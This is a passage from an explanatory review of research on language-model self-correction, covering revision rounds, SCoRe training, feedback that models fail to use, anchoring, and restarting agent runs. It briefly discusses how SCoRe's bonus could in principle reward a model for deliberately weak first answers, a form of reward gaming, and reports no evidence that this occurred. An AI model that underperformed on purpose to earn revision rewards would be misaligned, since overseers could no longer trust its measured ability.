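| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| BabyVision | 388 | 19.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% |

In total, revising until satisfied produced 17 more right answers out of 861, and the stricter version produced 29 more. The model accepted most of its first drafts unless told not to. Models in 2023 did worse after reviewing their answers, but this model's only loss was one question on GPQA-Diamond.

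It is less clear that the model found its errors. In Qin and colleagues' own method, Sonnet solves each problem several times without seeing its earlier solutions, then chooses or combines the answers. This produced 38 more right answers than a single attempt, and it was cheaper than the strict version of *Self-Refine* on the two benchmarks where the paper compares average costs. Much of the gain from revision could therefore come from trying again.

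### Training a model to correct itself

If models rarely correct themselves because their training seldom showed them how, it might help to collect cases in which a model turned a wrong answer into a right one and train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* and found two problems. The model learned to repair the kinds of mistakes in the collection, but after training it made different ones. It also tended to leave its answers unchanged, and with one version of the training data it never changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

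Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own current mistakes, but in practice the model still soon stopped changing its answers. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by improving a poor first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the reward does not favour improvement.

Kumar and colleagues designed their method, SCoRe, to prevent this. It works as follows:

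1. The model answers a problem. It then receives a standard message that there might be an error and that it should correct the error, if any. It writes a second answer.
2. During training, a program compares both answers with the known one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0.
3. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can therefore improve only by learning to revise.
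4. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first), where α is a positive number.
5. In use, the model gets the same message after its first answer, but no program checks either answer.

Suppose α is 2. Changing a wrong answer to a right one then adds a bonus of 2 to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and leaving correctness unchanged adds nothing. This encourages the model to learn to revise, but training could in principle also favour poor first answers, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. There is no clear sign that it did, since first answers in mathematics were 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus.

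After this training, the model's final accuracy in mathematics was 64.4%, compared with 41.4% for the original model after it reviewed its own answers. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro the same way on short programs, and its final accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 56.7% for the original. These differences can be divided exactly into three parts using their figures.

| Source of the improvement | Mathematics | Short programs |
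|---|---|---|
| More accurate first answers | +7.4 points | −1.3 points |
| More wrong answers repaired | +1.2 points | +7.3 points |
| Fewer right answers spoiled | +14.4 points | +1.9 points |
| Total | +23.0 points | +7.9 points |

Whether training teaches error detection or better first answers depends on the task. In mathematics, the largest part of the gain came from no longer ruining right answers. The original model had spoiled 30% of its right answers during review, which lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Skipping the review would have avoided that loss. Compared with the original model's first answers, SCoRe gained 11.8 points, 7.4 from better first answers and 4.4 from revision. For programs, almost the whole gain came from repairs, although that amounts to about 12 more repaired programs out of 164.

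In mathematics, the trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and made 2.3% of its right ones wrong, so it had learned more than to leave its work alone. Changing a right answer to a different one makes it wrong, so the model must have changed wrong answers at least six times as often as right ones. It may have detected its errors. It may also have solved each problem again, which could produce the same pattern because a model's answers tend to vary more between attempts on problems that are harder for it.

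Two further results favour SCoRe over plain retries. Training the model only on first answers raised their accuracy to 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% after the model reviewed them, so better problem-solving did not by itself bring better revision. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, generating 16 solutions and revising each once gained 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for a majority vote over 32 independent solutions. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision and note that later rounds may be less effective.

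### Agents that assess their own steps

An agent reviewing its run can notice that a door stayed shut or that a search found nothing. Under the strict definition, this is only partly self-correction, because those results are outside evidence. But they seldom show whether the agent is on course to complete the task, so the agent has to judge that for itself.

In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents made such a judgement before every action. The model reads the run so far, labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative, and gives a short reason. It then chooses the next action with this note in its context. The table gives success rates before any training, without and with the notes. ScienceWorld is a text game involving simple science experiments.

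| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.2% → 21.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 4.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3% → 58.6% | 9.9% → 10.4% | 11.3% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2% → 55.5% | 3.1% → 10.0% | 7.8% → 13.3% |

The notes helped a great deal on ALFWorld, where progress is easy to recognise because each task consists of a few obvious stages. The gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks, where all three models did better with Reflexion, which learns from failed attempts, than with the notes. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the notes depends on how familiar the task is. They did not compare the notes with equally long notes without an assessment, so some of the benefit may come from the additional reasoning.

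They also trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. For Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, this training alone gave a success rate of 86.7%. Agents that also wrote notes during training and use reached 91.4%. The rate rose to 96.9% when each positive label in the notes added 0.1 to the reward and each negative label subtracted 0.1. Across all models and benchmarks, the full method beat training without notes by 5.7 to 24.3 points.

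The agent's judgements were not reliable enough to serve as a reward from the start of training. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the success rate was 39.7% when the judgements counted toward the reward from the first step, 49.2% when they never counted, and 56.3% when the researchers introduced them later and phased them out before the end. The judgements improved with training. When Wang, Wu and colleagues kept the acting model fixed and gave it notes from later and later versions of the note-writing model, the acting model performed better. This is more direct evidence than SCoRe provides that a model can learn to assess its work as well as do it better.

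Both methods need outside feedback during training, either known answers or a signal that the task is complete, but not in use. The model also has to practise on its own current mistakes. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried teaching Qwen3-1.7B to write notes by imitating a much larger model before the reinforcement learning began. It learned to imitate the larger model, but the notes brought no lasting benefit, probably because the runs they were based on no longer resembled what the agent was doing.

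## How many rounds of correction help

Kumar and colleagues trained their model to revise each answer once, but a person or program using it can ask for more revisions and has to decide when another is no longer worthwhile.

### A model with constant rates

Suppose a model answers a large set of questions and then revises its answers in rounds. Every round repairs a share *r* of the answers that are wrong at that point and breaks a share *d* of those that are right. If *A*ₜ is the accuracy after *t* rounds, then

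*A*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)·*A*ₜ + *r*·(1 − *A*ₜ).

Accuracy stops changing once a round breaks as many answers as it repairs, which happens at

*A*\* = *r*/(*r* + *d*).

The distance to this limit shrinks by the same factor every round:

*A*\* − *A*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *r* − *d*)·(*A*\* − *A*ₜ).

The first round therefore gives a fraction *r* + *d* of the total improvement that unlimited rounds would give, and each later round gives the same fraction of the remaining improvement. In the table, both models start at 50% accuracy and change 5% of their right answers to wrong ones in each round.

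| Rounds | Accuracy if *r* = 20% | Accuracy if *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 63.1% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 77.0% | 90.8% |
| No limit | 80.0% | 90.9% |

The weaker reviser needs about eight rounds to get 90% of its gain, because 0.75⁸ is about 0.10. The stronger one, which also reaches a higher level, needs about three, because 0.45³ is about 0.09.

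The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. With the rates in the middle column, a model that starts at 95% falls to 91% after one round and 86% after three, and approaches 80% with further rounds. A round leaves accuracy unchanged only when accuracy is already at the limit, so if the first round lowers accuracy, more rounds at the same rates will lower it further.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) used these two rates to analyse repeated self-correction and tested seven models on mathematics and commonsense questions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for o4-mini, and fell for the other four, including GPT-5. A breaking rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

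The 0.5% boundary seems very strict, but it makes sense for models that are usually right. If a model repairs 10% of its wrong answers per round, its accuracy approaches 83% when it also breaks 2% of its right answers per round, and 95% when it breaks 0.5%. The boundary probably reflects how accurate these models already were on these questions, and it may not hold for harder tasks.

Liu and Meng also had GPT-4o-mini verify its answer before revising it. This cut its breaking rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. At a 2% breaking rate, even a model with perfect first answers would lose only about two points in one round, so most of the 6.2-point loss must have built up in later rounds.

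### Why the rates change

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the formula earlier, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), and tested it on eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close, and Llama 3 8B's rates hardly changed from round to round. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. Accuracy settled at the same level each time, so it fell when all the starting answers were correct.

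This experiment made constant rates likely, because each round repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer. An agent normally keeps its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context, so its third revision starts from different text than its first.

A round of correction can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model and the material it receives. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a model revised 357 short programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it worked from the usual material and 100 when it also received supporting material from another model. In another experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading Mistral's worked solutions. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed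 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

A repair rate therefore describes how well a model does one kind of revision on one set of tasks, not the model in general. Reitich found that average rates measured on one mix of easy and hard problems could be poor predictors for another mix. But combining rates measured separately for two successive operations gave roughly the right total, at least on the problems used to measure them.

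Repair rates also fall because the easy repairs come first. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other 50 have none. The first round repairs 20 answers, or 20%. The second repairs 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the third about 7 of 68, or 11%. A constant rate of 20% would repair 89 answers in ten rounds if no round broke a right answer, but here the total can never exceed 50. The rate fell even with the very specific feedback of *RefineBench*, where Claude Opus 4.1 reduced its failures by 77% in the first round, 69% in the second and roughly half in each of the next two.

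Debugging shows the same decay. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten attempts to repair faulty programs, and 53% of the total improvement came from the first repair attempt. A faulty program was 36 times more likely to recover if another initial attempt at the same task had passed, so some tasks had a reasonable repair rate and others almost none. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed exactly the same through all ten repair attempts, and this rose to about 49% when the model could see the full history of its attempts. Seeing the history did not improve recovery overall, and it lowered the recovery rate on a set of competition problems by 7.5 percentage points.

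A model's ability to check its own work can also decline over several rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports this decline for a method in which a model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts and tries to find the faulty one. The method corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong and introduced errors into 3.9% of those that were right. At those rates, it improves accuracy only for models whose initial accuracy is below about 73%.

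Anyone who uses the formula has to record which answers changed, because accuracy alone isn't enough to determine the rates. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before one review and 183 after it. Reitich points out that GPT-4 could have repaired anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong answers and still produced these totals. After a second review, the total was 178. If the rates were constant, the three totals would imply that GPT-4 repaired 32% of its wrong answers and broke 6% of its right ones per round, and that its accuracy would approach 85% with further rounds. But such estimates are fragile, since one more right answer after the second review would raise the estimated repair rate to 44%.

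### Six models with almost unlimited attempts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a much larger experiment on repeated attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tasks came from five benchmarks:

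- 86 tasks from Terminal-Bench
- 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro
- 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the multiple-choice questions removed so that agents couldn't work through the options
- 100 medical conversations from HealthBench, which scores replies against criteria written by doctors
- 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check

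Each run worked as follows:

1. The agent works on the task and submits an answer.
2. In the condition without feedback, it learns only that the program has saved the answer. In the condition with oracle feedback, it learns whether the answer is right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned.
3. In both conditions, a message asks the agent to consider whether its approach is likely to be correct, and then to refine the answer or try something substantially different.
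4. The run ends when the agent has used its token budget (5 to 30 million, depending on the benchmark) or when another model judges at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. With oracle feedback, it also ends at the first fully correct answer.

Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and each model had five runs per task in each condition. In the table, the gain is the highest share of tasks solved minus the share solved at the first submission.

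| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain, with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 | 5 |
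| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 | 13 |

The submission counts include the first answer, so three submissions mean two rounds of correction. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, two or three rounds brought nearly all the benefit. Humanity's Last Exam took 11 or 12 rounds to reach that point, most of them short attempts at an answer.

The number of correction rounds is a poor measure of how much they help. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents needed about as many submissions with feedback as without, but gained 2.7 times as much with feedback. Feedback also significantly raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, but its effect on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant.

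The contrast on Terminal-Bench, 5 submissions against 14, is less informative than it looks because a few late successes can change the count a lot. The last tenth of an 8.4-point gain is less than one point, or about 20 of the 2,580 runs in that condition. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that feedback helps agents decide sooner when to stop or change their approach. But in their analysis of the runs that eventually succeeded, feedback did not reliably reduce the number of submissions before the first right answer, and it slightly increased that number on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback may mainly keep agents searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

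These results also contradict the assumption of a constant repair rate. With oracle feedback, the run ends at the first right answer, so no later round can break it and *d* is zero. If the repair rate were constant, the agent would then eventually solve every task. But only 49.5% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended with a right answer, and 65% to 69% on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Most of the other runs were stopped because the agent kept giving the same answer. The plateau may therefore be less final than it looks, since the agent might have changed its answer after the third repetition if the run had continued.

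### Credit for the best answer

A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, so the measured curves could never fall. This is reasonable with oracle feedback, because the agent stops once it is right. Without feedback, an agent can submit a right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. The run still counts as a success, although a user would normally receive the last answer.

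When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working repair kept it. The gains without feedback are therefore realistic for SWE-Bench Pro but too high for most of the other benchmarks, unless someone can pick out the best submission. A small pilot suggests that a language model can sometimes do this well enough to recover much of the difference.

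Some of HealthBench's gain may also come from errors in the scoring. For this analysis, a reply passed if it scored at least 0.38, the median of the best scores across runs. The scoring model differed from two stronger judges by more than 0.2 on about a third of the replies checked. Its scores were too high as often as too low, but these errors don't cancel when only the best score counts, because the best of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of tries even if the replies never improve.

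Newer models tended to gain less from repeated submission than older ones on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, because they solved more tasks on the first attempt. On HealthBench, they gained somewhat more. These patterns are tentative because they come from only six models.

### When the work has no single right answer

Several smaller studies tested correction on texts, instructions or plans rather than answers to test questions. Most stopped after one to three rounds, and in one the second round made the results worse.

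In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026), four GPT-4o mini agents listed the weaknesses of machine-learning papers. A judge, also GPT-4o mini, scored each list out of ten and sent comments to agents whose lists scored below eight. The table averages the judge's scores for depth, originality, usefulness and coverage of topics.

| Agent's task | No feedback | One round | Two rounds |
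|---|---|---|---|
| Extract weaknesses that the paper states | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Infer weaknesses that it doesn't state | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Criticise the paper as a reviewer would | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Compare the paper with related work | 7.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

The first round of correction improved 15 of the 16 separate scores. The second lowered 12 of them, and two agents ended slightly below where they had started. Only the weakest agent kept improving, perhaps because it had the most room to improve. Since the same model wrote the comments and gave the scores, even the first round's gains may partly reflect that model's preferences.

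A quality score can rise when a model improves what it has already written, even if it leaves more out. In a separate measure, Al Azher and colleagues compared the limitations Llama 3 8B gave for each paper with a list of those its authors and peer reviewers had named. Feedback raised the share of the model's points that matched the list from 36.6% to 44.8%, but the share of the list that its points covered fell from 66.5% to 53.8%.

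In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B checked its responses against each requirement of an instruction and revised only the parts that fell short. Quality levelled off after about three rounds while processing time kept climbing steeply, so Park set three as the maximum. In cases where the framework had improved compliance with the instruction, another model preferred the revised response to the first draft in 66% of comparisons. This is weak evidence about how revision affects a typical response, because only 11,686 of 30,000 responses scored higher after revision when Park built the framework's training data.

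Cost can limit the number of correction rounds before quality levels off. *PMMC* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prepare an assistant to find facts in long records of conversations and images. One model predicts questions that users might ask, another writes a small search program for each, and a third runs the program and can request changes. The deployed version allows two rounds of changes. The researchers tried a third round but left it out because it made preparation too expensive.

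With a small Qwen model, the checks and revisions together raised the scores on two benchmarks from 53.4 to 56.2 and from 54.6 to 57.8, but used 70% more tokens in preparation. An extra round could be worthwhile for users who ask many questions about the same records, since the extra tokens are spread across those questions, but wasteful for someone who asks only a few.

The skill of the reviser can matter more than the number of rounds. *Write, Execute, Refine* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite an agent's instructions for using tools after reading records of successful and failed runs. The model's rewards depended on whether agents succeeded with the new instructions. Compared with having no such instructions, the trained reviser raised agents' success rates by 7.8 points on one benchmark and 6.1 on another.

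Without this training, the same model did 10.0 and 12.5 points worse in an identical procedure. Peng and colleagues' figures imply that agents did about 2 and 6 points worse with the untrained reviser than with no instructions at all. More rounds with that reviser would probably not have been worthwhile.

### More rounds or more attempts

The tokens for further rounds could instead go to independent attempts that start from scratch. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by splitting the same token budget in different ways. One agent could get the whole budget, or ten could each get a tenth of it, and the group succeeded if any of the ten submitted a right answer. Each of the ten could still revise its work within its share.

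| Benchmark | One run with the full budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Ten runs did better than one long run on every benchmark, but on the first three only when the budget was close to the maximum. With a smaller budget, it was better on those three to let one agent keep working. This makes sense for tasks such as repairing software, where an agent may need a million tokens or more before it can submit anything useful. A question from Humanity's Last Exam requires less preparation, and a fresh start can lead to an answer the first run would never have considered.

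This comparison is kinder to independent attempts than ordinary use would be, for two reasons.

Someone has to recognise the right answer among the ten runs, which is harder for a medical reply than for code with good tests. HealthBench's noisy scoring probably inflates the result further, since ten runs give more chances of getting a high score by luck.

The runs also had equal token budgets but did not necessarily use the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% to 4% of runs used up their tokens, because most ended when the agent repeated itself or got the answer right. A single agent with five million tokens may therefore have stopped with most of them unused, while ten agents kept producing new attempts. The table shows results for a given token limit, which isn't quite the same as results for a given amount of money.

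The same number of tokens can also differ in price. Much of the token count in a long run comes from rereading earlier text, and providers often charge less for text they have already processed. Ten short runs may therefore cost more than one long run, although they can run at the same time and finish sooner.

The case for revision has become stronger since 2023, when Huang and colleagues found that voting over independent answers beat mutual criticism. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that a model they had trained to revise did better by revising each solution than by generating more of them. In the Institute's experiment, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs on all five benchmarks, and the trend was clearest on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierMath, the three newest models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, solved fewer problems with ten runs than with one. FrontierMath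 had only 12 problems in this experiment, but Opus 4.6 also did better with a single run on Terminal-Bench.

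## Why agents fail to use correct feedback, and when to start again

Another round of correction is worthwhile only if the model acts on it. When a revision fails, the feedback may have been vague or wrong, or the model may not have used it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes by giving models repeated rounds of feedback, written with access to the correct answer, and counting the answers that stayed wrong.

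### Ten rounds of good feedback

The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine sets of questions: competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), exams in many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. One kind was ordinary, and the other required the models to apply the rules of base 16 to familiar-looking numbers.

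Each question went through the same loop:

1. The model answers. If the answer is right, the question is finished.
2. If it is wrong, a feedback model reads the question, all the attempts so far, the correct answer and, where one exists, a worked solution. It explains which step is wrong and how to proceed without revealing the answer. A filter masks the answer if it slips through.
3. The model tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its context. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

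Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of oracle feedback. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer. They also tested feedback that the answering model wrote itself, with the same access, and a bare statement that the answer was wrong.

Accuracy typically rose fast for two to four rounds and then slowed. It always levelled off below the estimated accuracy of a model that acted on all the sound feedback it received. The best models ended 15 to 25 points below that estimate on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about five to seven problems. On base-16 multiplication, no model passed 20%.

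Another model, o4-mini, judged what had gone wrong on the questions that the two Claude models never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the Claude model and the question set, to the model not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Its labels matched human annotators' labels in 96% of a sample.

Jiang and colleagues call this "resistance", which is probably too strong a word. A model can understand that step 4 is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly, and that seems to be what happened in the base-16 experiments. In the *RefineBench* experiments, where the feedback specified the missing content, Claude Opus 4.1 eventually satisfied nearly every request.

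The multiple-choice results are harder to explain as inability. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with detailed feedback and 85.9% when told only that its answer was wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. Even a model that got every question wrong at first and then guessed at random nine times would end above 92%. Maverick must have kept repeating options it had been told were wrong, and Jiang and colleagues found the same repetition on the other multiple-choice sets.

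The Llama models ran at temperature 0, which encourages repetition, so the researchers raised the temperature with each round. This made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They then had the model generate 25 answers per round, threw out any it had given before, and picked one of the rest at random. That helped more, but not enough to reach the target. On multiple-choice questions, some of this gain comes from the program eliminating options, which doesn't require the model to understand the feedback.

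They also looked for a cause, but mostly ruled out possible ones. A model's confidence in its first answer didn't predict whether it would improve. Neither did the subject's popularity on Wikipedia (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data) or the number of reasoning steps a problem needs. Different models got stuck on different questions.

These tests all compare some questions with others, so they could not have detected a cause that affects every question equally. One possible cause of this kind is the model's own wrong answers, which were in its context during every retry.

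### Staying close to the first attempt

Anchoring here means that a model stays close to its first attempt because that attempt is in its context. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measures this in small code models by comparing retries where the model is given its failed program with retries where it is given only the original request. With the failed program in context, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% without it.

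Retries stayed about as close to the old program with placebo feedback as with real feedback. So the model seems to stay close to the old program because it can see the code, and better-worded feedback may not change that.

Anchoring was about equally strong at every model size tested, but it reduced accuracy less in the larger models. Their failed programs were closer to working, so a small edit was more often the right response. If that trend continues, the leading models may lose little accuracy by starting from their own failed code. This is a guess, because even the largest model tested was small.

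The same thing happens with actions. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small agents can become more likely to make a tool call after seeing that exact call fail. The effect depends mostly on how the failed call appears in the transcript. When the error message repeated the failed call, as many error messages do, the agent became about twice as likely to make it again. Compared with after one failure, another attempt at the same call was about 28 times as likely after two failures and about 56 times as likely after three. (The paper gives these as differences in log-probability of 0.71, 3.33 and 4.03.) A clear instruction at the end of the transcript offset only about 3% of the total effect.

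If larger agents behave at all like this, each repeat of a failed call makes another repeat more likely, and removing the failed calls from the context should help more than another warning.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

A wrong answer in the context might also make unrelated later answers worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers, and on each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

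As such a run goes on, the context gets longer and fills with the model's own mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total carried over from earlier turns did not count as a new error.

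Smaller models became less accurate as the history grew longer, even when it contained no errors. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

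Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. For models without reasoning, showing only the most recent turns helped. Telling them to recheck their earlier work had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context window.

Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may affect them less than the experiment with DeepSeek-V3 suggests. But the reasoning models seemed to avoid it by not referring back to their earlier answers, and an agent halfway through a repair can't ignore its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, because they counted cases in which an agent kept repeating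 or building on its mistakes, and an agent can also do that because the task is too hard for it.

### Whether more feedback does harm

Another possible cause is overload. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) had two small models steer an agent to a target square on a grid, and added one kind of feedback at a time to the prompt. The table shows how often the agent reached the target in 100 games on each of two open grids.

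| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, 5×5 | Llama 3.1 8B, 16×16 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 5×5 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 98% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 98% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| + results of earlier moves | 96% | 64% | 0% | 82% |
| + reward for each move | 93% | 63% | 63% | 89% |
| + total reward so far | 95% | 79% | 61% | 99% |
| + model's summary of its own strategy | 33% | 0% | 88% | 69% |
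| Task description and strategy summary only | 0% | 0% | 81% | 87% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that performance declines as feedback accumulates, but their results are less regular than that. On the small grid, Llama still succeeded in 95% of games with four additions to the prompt, but its success rate collapsed when it also read its own summary of its strategy. With the summary alone, in a much shorter prompt, its success rate fell to zero. For Qwen on the same grid, adding the summary raised success from 61% to 88%. The amount of feedback can't be the main cause of these results. Llama seems to have followed bad advice in its own summary.

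These models are far weaker than current agents, and a simple conventional learning method solved every grid. The experiment's most useful lesson may be that a model's description of its own strategy can do more harm than anything else in its context. This matters for any method that passes a summary from one attempt to the next.

### Four responses to a run gone wrong

Most of these findings suggest that the failed attempt itself causes trouble, which raises the question of how much of it to keep.

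Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In its first six steps, the agent discovers that the tests need a local database, starts one, and sees three failures. At step 7 it wrongly decides that a time-zone error makes the login tokens expire early. By step 20 it has rewritten the date handling in four files and added a column to the database, and the tests still fail. The user then notices that the tokens expire early because the settings give their lifetime in minutes, but auth.ts reads it as seconds. The user can do any of the following.

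- Add a correction. The user explains the real cause and asks the agent to undo the date changes. The agent continues from step 20.
- Roll back. The user restores the files and the context to the end of step 6 and gives the explanation there.
- Edit the original request. The user adds the explanation to the first message, restores the files and sends the message again.
- Restart with what was learned. The user opens a new run and describes the task, the need for a database, the failed time-zone theory and the real cause. The old edits can come along as an optional patch.

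| Response | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correction | All 20 steps and the four changed files | Nothing, so it has to undo its own edits |
| Roll back to step 6 | The discovery about the database and the test output | The wrong diagnosis and the edits based on it |
| Edit the request | The improved request | Everything it found, including how to run the tests |
| Restart with what was learned | Whatever the user wrote down, and the old edits if it wants them | Its earlier reasoning and anything the user left out |

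The extra database column survives all four unless someone removes it, because restoring files doesn't touch the database.

In this example the user knows the answer, so any of the four would probably work. Similarly, the PAUSE plans worked about equally well after resuming and after restarting. The choice should matter more when the user can see only that the run is going badly.

### Corrections and restarts on the same tasks

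Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, compared corrections with two kinds of restart on SWE-bench Verified. For the restarts, a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters stopped the run when failure looked likely, and the agent's model began again with an empty context. In a cold restart, the model received nothing from the first run. In the other kind, it could inspect and apply the first run's edits, which were not applied at the start and came with a note warning that they might be wrong.

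The researchers generated the corrections by reproducing SWE-PRM, a fixed-interval monitor, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser. Each figure below comes from five runs on each of 100 tasks.

| Agent | Alone | Inserted corrections | Cold restart | Restart with the old edits on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
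| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

Offering the old edits raised the success rate of all three agents by a statistically significant amount compared with each agent alone. The advantage over a cold restart was clear for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three agents combined, but not for either of the other two separately. Corrections appeared to help the weakest agent and hurt the strongest, though neither change was quite significant (*p* = 0.050 and 0.060). Sonnet 4 came out in 2025 and may be no better at these tasks than Qwen3.6-27B. If so, the strongest agent's loss fits the pattern that advice helps when the adviser is the stronger model.

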